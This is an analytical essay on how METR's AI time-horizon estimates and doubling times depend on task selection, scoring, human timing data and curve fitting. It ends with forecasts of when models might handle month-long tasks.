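Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress was slower on tasks closer to real work. They rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as limited resources, a novel problem or an environment that changes during the task. The average task had 3.2 of these properties. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

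Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, and the team found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is consistent with messier tasks having lower success rates but the same rate of improvement.

In the same data, no model had solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which is closer to real software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* therefore argues that METR should have made this its main result. The low score is a good reason not to read the published horizons as a measure of what models could do in a real job, but it isn't evidence of slower growth.

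If anything, success rates that rise in parallel suggest slightly faster progress on the messy tasks. In the simple model with σ = 2, an AI agent needs 1.5 doublings of ability to go from solving 10% of tasks of a given length to 30%, but only about one to go from 50% to 70%.

The narrow range of tasks is a bigger problem for this evidence. Even the messiest tasks in the suite were self-contained enough to run repeatedly and clear enough for a program to score. We can't learn much about work with 12 messiness properties by comparing tasks that have an average of 3 with tasks that have slightly more. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* has the same problem. It tested whether features expected to favour AI predicted better results within METR's suite, and almost none did. Its author still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of work than at others, and suspects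 that the difference is larger outside a suite restricted to automatically gradable software tasks. The result could also mean that these features matter less than people expect.

### Automatic and holistic scoring

Lenient tests let through code that does not work, and even a test that catches every malfunction accepts working code that nobody would want to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested early-2025 AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and compared automatic scoring with a holistic judgement of whether the project could use the result. The agents often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

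In a larger comparison with similar results, human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench patches that had passed the automatic tests, mainly for poor code quality and breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026).

Stricter scoring shortens horizons by more than one might expect from the rejection rate. Suppose that reviewers accept 70% of the patches that pass the tests, whatever their length. To have half of its patches accepted, a model must pass the tests 71% of the time. With σ = 2, this makes its horizon 54% shorter. If reviewers accept only half of the passing patches, a model would need to pass the tests every time to reach a 50% success rate, so it has no 50% horizon.

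If the acceptance rate stays at 70% for all models, the doubling time doesn't change. But the acceptance rate might rise as models write better code. Suppose it rises from 60% to 80% over 28 months, while the horizon under automatic scoring doubles four times. The horizon under holistic scoring then doubles 5.3 times, so its doubling time is 5.3 months instead of 7, and automatic scoring makes progress look slower than it is.

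It makes progress look too fast if reviewers find more to object to in longer patches. If they accept 80% of passing patches at the length of the first model's horizon but 60% at the length of the last model's, the holistic horizon doubles only 2.7 times in the 28 months, a doubling time of more than 10 months. The 18 tasks can't show which case is closer to reality, because the agents were all from the same period. Finding out would require reviewers to judge patches from several generations of models by the same standard, without knowing which model wrote them.

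### Judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update

Some work cannot be scored automatically, even in principle. In September, METR (2026) used two tests of such work when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Sunlight has an agent carry out open-ended research and write a report, and LMCA tests conceptual argument. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which combined much longer software tasks with tasks that depend on judgement.

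In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, the exponential trend continued on the software tasks.

Models improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff. These ratings show a low level of ability, but they don't provide a growth rate to compare with the software trend, because either a small or a large improvement could move a model over the bar. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks without a clear check to remain hard to establish.

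The choice of tasks also matters in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark of research judgement, even though it has a numerical score. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and models then had to say which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The team estimated that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

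To get a reliable answer key, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence and tended to agree. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it removes the proposals on which experts differ, and experts differ on many important research decisions. A task without an automatic score still needs an answer that enough people accept, so practical requirements still narrow the sample.

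### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the broadest evidence on growth. It estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks and, by a separate method, for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
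| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | not comparable | doubling about every 20 months |

Visual computer use means operating programs and websites through a screen or browser, as a person would. AI's time horizons are much lower on these tasks than on software tasks, which puts visual computer use about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. In contrast, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

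These results support the view that the practical requirements mainly affect the level of a trend rather than its growth rate. Domains whose horizons differ by a factor of 50 or more were improving at roughly the same rate, none grew more slowly than exponentially, and the two halves of METR's suite in the messiness analysis showed similar trends. If so, agents may be years behind in messy, poorly specified work, but their horizons there are doubling about as fast as on the benchmarks. A forecaster could then apply the published doubling time to a lower starting point.

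The domains agree only loosely, since the "similar" range includes doubling times of both two and six months, which correspond to 64-fold and fourfold growth over a year. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, the estimates also depend on METR's assumption that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own suite (b = 0.6). METR then looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

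This applies to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer screen. Suppose every OSWorld task takes a person about 155 seconds, and a model's score rises from 40% to 60%. With b = 0.6, its horizon rises from 97 seconds to just over four minutes, or by 1.35 doublings. If b were really 1.2, the same scores would mean half as many doublings, and the doubling time would be twice as long. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark for which it also had more detailed scores. The true b was much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut method made the trend look too steep.

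METR also excluded from its main comparison any benchmark where longer tasks were barely harder for most models, since a time horizon has little meaning there. This ruled out questions about videos, where video length hardly affected success. The exclusion was reasonable, but it left the domains where a time-horizon trend was most likely to look orderly.

A more serious objection is that the domains are a biased sample. People tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect models to acquire soon, and METR acknowledged that this would bias the comparison towards domains with fast progress. It also said it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

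Selection of this kind would raise the measured average growth rate and make the domains look more alike. Suppose that growth rates across all kinds of work are normally distributed, with a mean of one doubling a year and a standard deviation of half a doubling. If people build benchmarks only for kinds of work with above-average growth, the benchmarked domains average 1.4 doublings a year, and the typical doubling time appears to be 8.6 months instead of 12. The standard deviation among those domains is 0.3 doublings a year, 40% lower than across all kinds of work. Close agreement between benchmarked domains is therefore weaker evidence for a common growth rate than agreement between randomly chosen domains would be.

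Self-driving was the only series in METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark, and it grew the slowest. One case proves little, particularly since cars must be far more reliable than a 50% success rate and face physical and legal limits on testing. But the difference in growth rates is large. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

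## Too few long tasks and incomplete human timings

The practical need for self-contained, repeatable tasks also keeps most tasks short. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January 2026 version has 31, according to METR, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When a model can do most of these long tasks, its time horizon depends on a guess about how it would perform on even longer ones. It also depends on how long the longest tasks take humans, which has been measured for only a few of them.

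### Models near the end of the suite

Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take 16 hours, and a model solves all ten. This result is censored, because it suggests that the model's horizon is longer than 16 hours but not how much longer. If the tasks are independent and b = 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The chance is 7% for a horizon of 64 hours, 42% for 256 hours and 76% for 1,024 hours. A longer horizon always fits a perfect score better, so the scores set a lower limit on the horizon but no upper limit.

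A model that fails some of the longest tasks gets a finite estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on b, the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its estimated horizon is 23 hours if b = 0.9, 40 hours if b = 0.6 and 88 hours if b = 0.4. The analyst has to estimate b from shorter tasks and assume that success keeps falling at the same rate beyond eight hours.

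METR's suite reached this stage in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, because there are too few long tasks to rule out a very long horizon. It spans 3.6 doublings, or about 25 months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

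On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". It was the last model on that version of the chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

An analyst still fitting a trend has to decide how to record models above the limit. Recording them at the limit makes progress look slower. Suppose five models, released seven months apart, have true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the analyst records the last two as 16 hours, the fitted doubling time is 14 months instead of seven.

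Leaving out every model with an estimate above 16 hours also biases the trend. If two models both have true horizons of 16 hours, their estimates might by chance be 11 and 23 hours, and the trend would include only the lower one.

### How analysis choices change the longest horizons

In a March 2026 METR note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry replaced the usual logistic curve with about ten alternatives. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others made almost no assumption about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon about twice the shortest. Most other models' horizons changed less.

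One alternative gave all models the same slope, which shortened Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. It predicted results on unseen task families best, which is a reason to prefer it. But that test could only use tasks already in the suite, so it can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected that month also involved the slope. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too flat. Flattening a curve tilts it around the middle of the suite, so the mistake tended to move the 50% crossing, and therefore the horizon, to longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones. This made the trend too steep.

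A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of the suite is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. When Barry left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The main cause was RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry found that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this type of task, in which a model tries to optimise a result. A suite with five long tasks of another kind might therefore have given it a much shorter horizon.

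The same problem had appeared with shorter tasks a year earlier. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics.

### Adding longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the suite needed much longer tasks, since contractors had finished most of the original ones in eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to make. In a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa explained that METR had already spent more than $150,000 and had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

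Timing people on long tasks is another obstacle. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. For a task that takes a month of work, or 160 hours, four attempts would take 640 hours, a quarter of the total time spent on all human attempts in the original study.

It is also unclear what counts as a month-long task. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Cotra argues that many large software projects are close to being collections of short tasks. One person debugging a failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can divide a month of programming into parts and work on them in parallel.

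If agents could divide projects in the same way, a model that reliably handled two-week tasks might also handle much longer ones. Its horizon could then grow from weeks to years with little further improvement, much as it can grow from 2 to 30 minutes on the flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's curve. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a large team rather than one person.

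The longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues have estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. The tasks that models fail put an upper limit on a horizon, which the old suite could no longer do for the strongest models. But if the estimates are twice the true times, a horizon in that range will also be about twice as long as it should be.

### What failed human attempts reveal

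Estimated times were already a problem before the November update. In the January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks in the whole suite, mostly because nobody had timed the task or too few people had succeeded.

Even a measured human time is incomplete, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and many attempts fail. If METR scored its human testers as it scores models, the average tester would have a 50% horizon of about one hour. The comparison isn't quite fair to the testers because, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out, people can give up, while the AI agents in the original study had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers.

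A failed attempt can be a censored observation. If someone stops after four hours without a solution, the task would have taken that person more than four hours. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others stop at four hours without finishing. METR's rule gives the task a human time of two hours, although the other two people would have needed more than four.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics first developed for studying lifespans, can use all three attempts. Its simplest model is the exponential, which assumes that a person who is still working has the same chance of finishing in every hour. Call this rate λ. The probability of the three results is then proportional to

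λe^(−2λ) · e^(−4λ) · e^(−4λ) = λe^(−10λ)

The first factor is for the person who succeeded at two hours, and the other two are for the people who had not finished by four hours. The product is largest when λ = 1/10, so the estimated average time is 10 hours. In general, this estimate is the total time everyone spent divided by the number of successes.

That is five times METR's figure, but the exponential model is a crude description of work. It assumes that someone still working on a ten-hour task after nine hours is no more likely to finish in the next hour than they were in the first. If completion times instead follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Barry found among human attempts, the best estimate of the typical time is about five hours. Including the failures clearly raises the estimate, but with three attempts, the size of the increase depends mostly on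 the assumed model.

Ignoring failures does the most harm when people work under a fixed time limit. The table uses the same bell curve with a limit of eight hours.

| Typical time without a limit | Share who finish within eight hours | Geometric mean of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

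Only unusually fast people finish the longest tasks, so the recorded times make those tasks look shorter than they are. The recorded time rises by only 1.5 doublings while the typical time rises by three, so in a suite that used recorded times, a true doubling time of seven months would appear to be about 14 months. METR avoids part of this problem by estimating times for tasks with too few successes, but its results then depend on those estimates.

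### When the correction goes wrong

Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the team left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Survival analysis would have increased the measured task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that METR gives human success rates little weight because its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. The post argues that these imperfect data are still a better standard than a fixed 50% success rate at every length.

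An interrupted attempt can still be used in the calculation. If a tester works normally for four hours and then leaves for an appointment, those four hours are good evidence that the task takes longer. The calculation goes wrong when the recorded hours don't reflect a fair attempt. In the example, one of the two people who stopped at four hours might have lost interest after reading the instructions and left the clock running. Without that attempt, the exponential estimate falls from 10 hours to six.

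A wrong answer is harder to interpret. A tester who submits one after an hour may have misunderstood the question, in which case more time would not have helped. Someone without the necessary expertise might never solve the task, so their failure is weak evidence of how long a qualified person would need. Treating every failure as "not finished yet" can therefore make the estimated completion time too high.

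The correction can also be too small. Survival analysis assumes that people who stop were as likely to finish soon as those who continue. But people often give up because they are far from a solution, and in that case they would have needed longer than the model predicts.

ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to measure how incomplete human timings affect AI models' estimated time horizons, accounting for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human had solved. Counting failures lengthened the models' horizons by 28–47%, equivalent to 2.5–4 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

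The table for an eight-hour limit shows a much larger distortion than the reanalysis, which found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But nobody had measured human times for most of the longest tasks, and the reanalysis could not recover those missing times.

### Random errors in task lengths

Errors in human times can affect a trend even when they are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a suite has 80 tasks that really take four hours and 20 that really take 16, and evaluators put a tenth of each in the wrong group. Eight of the 26 tasks in the 16-hour group then really take four hours, while only two of the 74 in the four-hour group really take 16.

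Nearly a third of the tasks labeled as 16 hours are therefore much shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon and b = 0.6 would solve 31% of all the tasks with that label, instead of the 23% expected if the labels were correct. Stronger models' horizon estimates depend more on results from such tasks, so the errors mainly lengthen the estimates for those models.

In the first of two estimates of this effect, Barry capped every task length at eight hours, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates for a few very long tasks can't fully explain the results.

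The second method was to add more random error to the task lengths, measure how much the horizons grew, and extrapolate back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. In the fit that gave every model the same slope, the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two fits had differed by more than three hours before the correction and differed by less than 15 minutes after it, so errors in the task lengths may have caused much of the original disagreement.

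Barry warns against taking these figures too literally. Adding about as much random error as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The adjustment made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. This is consistent with the original study, where adding random errors to human times had a minimal effect because the leading models' horizons were still far shorter than the suite's longest tasks. If the 36% reduction is right, random errors make the recent trend too steep, and the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would be about 5.1 months instead of 4.6.

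With the standard fit, adjusting for errors and excluding the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from the published 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is at the bottom of the published interval. Barry found that most reasonable changes to the analysis shortened recent 50% horizons, so the published figure is more likely to be too long than too short for this kind of task.

### Errors that change the slope

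An error that changes all human times by the same percentage does not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length does, but the effect is smaller when the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. Suppose counting failures would make one-minute tasks 10% longer and 16-hour tasks 100% longer, with a steady increase in between. The tasks would then span 10.8 doublings instead of 9.9, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would be corrected to 6.4, a change of 8%. Kwa similarly argues in METR's note that errors related to length would not affect the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a range of about 10,000 to one.

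The argument is weaker for recent trends. Cunningham pointed out to Kwa that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose evaluators measured the shorter tasks correctly but estimated the longest ones at twice their true length. As the best models move from the measured tasks to the estimated ones, their measured horizons double one extra time. The next table shows the doubling time evaluators would measure in this case if the true one were seven months, and the doubling time they would measure if the estimates were half the true length.

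| Period covered by the trend | Long tasks estimated at twice their true length | Long tasks estimated at half their true length |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10,000-fold (13.3 doublings) | 6.5 months | 7.6 months |
| The last 16-fold growth (4 doublings) | 5.6 months | 9.3 months |

When estimates of human time are too high, the same error affects the recent trend about three times as much as the long one. The November 2026 tasks are vulnerable to this error because they extend the suite into a range where the human times are estimates.

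Measured times may contain another error that grows with difficulty, because METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Stronger people work faster, so their times would make hard tasks look too short compared with easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and asked METR for the data. If the measured doubling time was 7 months between ten-minute and eight-hour tasks, but the testers on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast, the true doubling time would be 5.9 months.

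Random assignment would not fully remove this bias, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and on a hard task those come mostly from the strongest testers. METR could estimate the effect by comparing people who have attempted the same easy tasks and checking whether the faster ones are also more likely to succeed on hard tasks.

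## How far doubling times and forecasts move

Reworking the human completion times barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but changing the tasks can change it more. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and rescored some of the same AI models, so its results show how much a published trend depends on the tasks used to measure it.

### METR's change of suite

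METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives the doubling times METR calculated on each suite.

| Models in the trend | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
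| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress. Strictly, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.

The trend steepened because horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR's table has estimates from both the old and new task suites for six models that were the best available at release. A straight line through these six gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 137 on the new one, almost the same proportional change as in METR's full trend. The last column shows how much each model contributed to the steeper line.

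| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change | Share of the steepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | 33% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | 5% |

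The two versions of GPT-4 account for nearly three quarters of the steepening. Their horizons lie on the flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's curve, so the trend since 2023 starts from values that depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. For the four leading models of 2025, which all have longer horizons, the two suites give nearly equal fitted doubling times of 124 and 120 days.

The new software explains only part of the change. It explains none of the change for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran the new tasks for that model on Vivaria, the older software. METR also tested three models on every combination of task suite and software.

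| | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |
| Doubling time from GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

Changing only the software shortens the doubling time between GPT-4o and o3 by 10 days, and changing only the tasks shortens it by 22 days. These figures are rough because each is based on two models, and METR's interval for GPT-4o's time horizon runs from about 3 to 12 minutes.

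### Could chance explain the difference?

The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls just inside the old suite's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval measures how much the doubling time would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks each time. The two suites share 155 tasks, 102 of them unaltered, so the difference may matter even though the new figure is inside the interval.

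Shared tasks push both estimates in the same direction, so chance should produce a smaller difference than it would between two separate suites. In symbols,

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 · Cov(new, old)

The covariance is zero for suites drawn independently and grows with the overlap. The published intervals give the two variances, and the number of shared tasks gives a rough covariance if every task counts equally. Two independent suites would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. That probability drops to 4% if only the 102 unaltered tasks count as shared, and to 0.3% if all 155 do.

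The true probability could be noticeably different, because METR weights tasks by family and also changed its software. Still, chance in which tasks were selected is a poor explanation. The new suite more likely differs systematically from the old one.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the old suite. Of the models it left out, some were no longer available, some had been well behind the leaders, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the tools that let a model run commands. These omissions explain little of the change since 2023, because the line through the same six models steepened just as much.

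METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These estimates matter more for the trend since 2019, because its earliest points could not move. A long trend is also hard to shift. If GPT-2's time horizon were 35% shorter, the doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would be 179 days instead of 187.

The unchanged 196 days also hides a change in when progress sped up, as the doubling times between pairs of leading models show.

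| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, February 2019 to March 2023 | 203 days | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2023 to February 2025 | 211 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, February to November 2025 | 115 days | 113 days |

The pace on the old suite was steady for six years and then nearly doubled, while on the new suite it picked up gradually. The new suite's 222-day doubling time for the first period combines an old estimate for GPT-2 with a new one for GPT-4, which may explain some of the gradual pick-up. If the new tasks would have cut GPT-2's horizon by 35%, as they did GPT-4's, that doubling time would be 203 days, the same as on the old suite. They might not have cut it that much, though, because every added task comes from HCAST, whose tasks take people at least a minute, and GPT-2's horizon was two seconds.

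### Results on other tasks

In the original time horizon study, the largest difference in doubling time is twofold, between SWE-bench Verified and METR's own suite. At the other end of the range, the pace of improvement did not clearly differ between the messier and less messy halves of METR's suite.

Leaving out tasks can change one model's horizon a lot while changing the trend only a little. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, but the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 lengthens only from 4.6 months to about 5.0, because the two models are more than seven doublings apart.

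The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of tasks. On the old suite, GPT-4o's horizon in May 2024 was barely longer than that of GPT-4's November 2023 version. The doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 147 days if measured from that GPT-4 version and 113 days if measured from GPT-4o. Moving the start by six months therefore changes the doubling time slightly more, in proportion, than METR's new suite changed the trend since 2023.

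This helps explain why analysts have published different figures for the same tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's fit to the old suite gave 109 days for all models since 2024. That fit included newer models, including Opus 4.5, and started just after a flat period.

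In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) across METR's old tasks and its much longer new ones. That is close to the pace of the leading models in 2025 on either earlier suite, so the new tasks show no sudden slowdown or another large jump. But the times humans need to complete the new tasks are estimates. A 3.6-month doubling time means 3.3 doublings a year. If the estimates were twice the true times, and the leading models moved from the old tasks to the new ones within that year, one of those doublings would come from the error, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months.

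### New tasks or faster progress

The old suite alone shows an acceleration. Its doubling time is 196 days for the whole period and 109 days since 2024, so growth since 2024 is 1.8 times as fast as over the whole period. Using the new suite's 89 days instead of 109 raises the ratio to 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the apparent acceleration was therefore present before METR changed any tasks.

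*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, treats faster growth as the update's most important news and puts the new pace at tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. Tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 110 days. The old suite had already given that doubling time for models since 2024, so a reader who learned of the faster pace from the update could easily attribute too much of it to the new tasks.

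Comparing the two suites can't reveal a bias they share. Both consist of self-contained tasks that a program can score, and both rely on estimated human times for most of their longest tasks. If newer models benefit more than older ones from either feature, both trends are too steep. Measures from outside these suites help only partly, because the shift towards reasoning benchmarks that Lewis describes may have skewed the main index that Epoch AI used as evidence of an acceleration.

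### The evidence on Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine whether the company's AI progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than on time horizons. A capability index can rank models that solve nearly all of METR's tasks, but its trend depends on which benchmarks and models it includes.

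Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first is right, part of Anthropic's measured acceleration comes from an error in the starting level, as with GPT-4 on METR's suites.

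The mix of benchmarks also affects the measured pace. Anthropic's index and Epoch's show different recent rates of progress. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. If coding now improves 2.2 times as fast as before and mathematics 1.2 times, an index that gives coding 70% of the weight and mathematics the rest shows progress 1.9 times as fast as before, while one that gives coding 30% shows 1.5 times. Both are correct for the skills they cover. Todd watches Anthropic's index more closely because coding skill matters more for AI that speeds up AI research.

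Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Adding recent unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well.

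These readings lead to different forecasts for the next year. METR's recent trend line rises by 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. At 1.63 times that pace, the index would gain 25 points. If there had only been a jump, it would gain 15. Epoch roughly equates five points with one doubling of the time horizon, so the gap between 15 and 29 points is almost three doublings after one year.

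A change in who measures the scores can also create a jump. Anthropic itself calculated the index scores for Mythos Preview, and *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic's figures are higher than Epoch's independent ones. If the gap is constant, a trend made only of Anthropic's figures still has the right slope, but one that begins with Epoch's figures and ends with Anthropic's is too steep.

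Outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this.

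### From doubling times to dates

The simplest forecast extends the exponential trend:

date = start + D · log₂(target / current)

D is the doubling time, "current" is the best model's horizon at the start of the forecast, and the logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the target. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes almost exactly five doublings. The table shows the waiting time for three targets, using METR's unrounded doubling times.

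| Target | Doublings | D = 196 days | D = 131 days | D = 89 days | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week, 40 hours | 2.9 | 570 days | 380 days | 258 days | 312 days |
| Working month, 167 hours | 5.0 | 974 days | 650 days | 440 days | 534 days |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | 8.6 | 1,676 days | 1,118 days | 758 days | 918 days |

Counting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, the best model would reach a horizon of one working month in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

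Only part of that spread comes from the tasks. If a forecaster uses models since 2023, switching from the old suite to the new one brings the forecast date for the working month forward by 171 days. With models since 2024, the switch brings it forward by 101 days. Keeping the old suite but using models since 2024 instead of since 2019 moves the date by 433 days. Whether the forecaster assumes the recent pace will last therefore affects the date more than twice as much as the change of suite.

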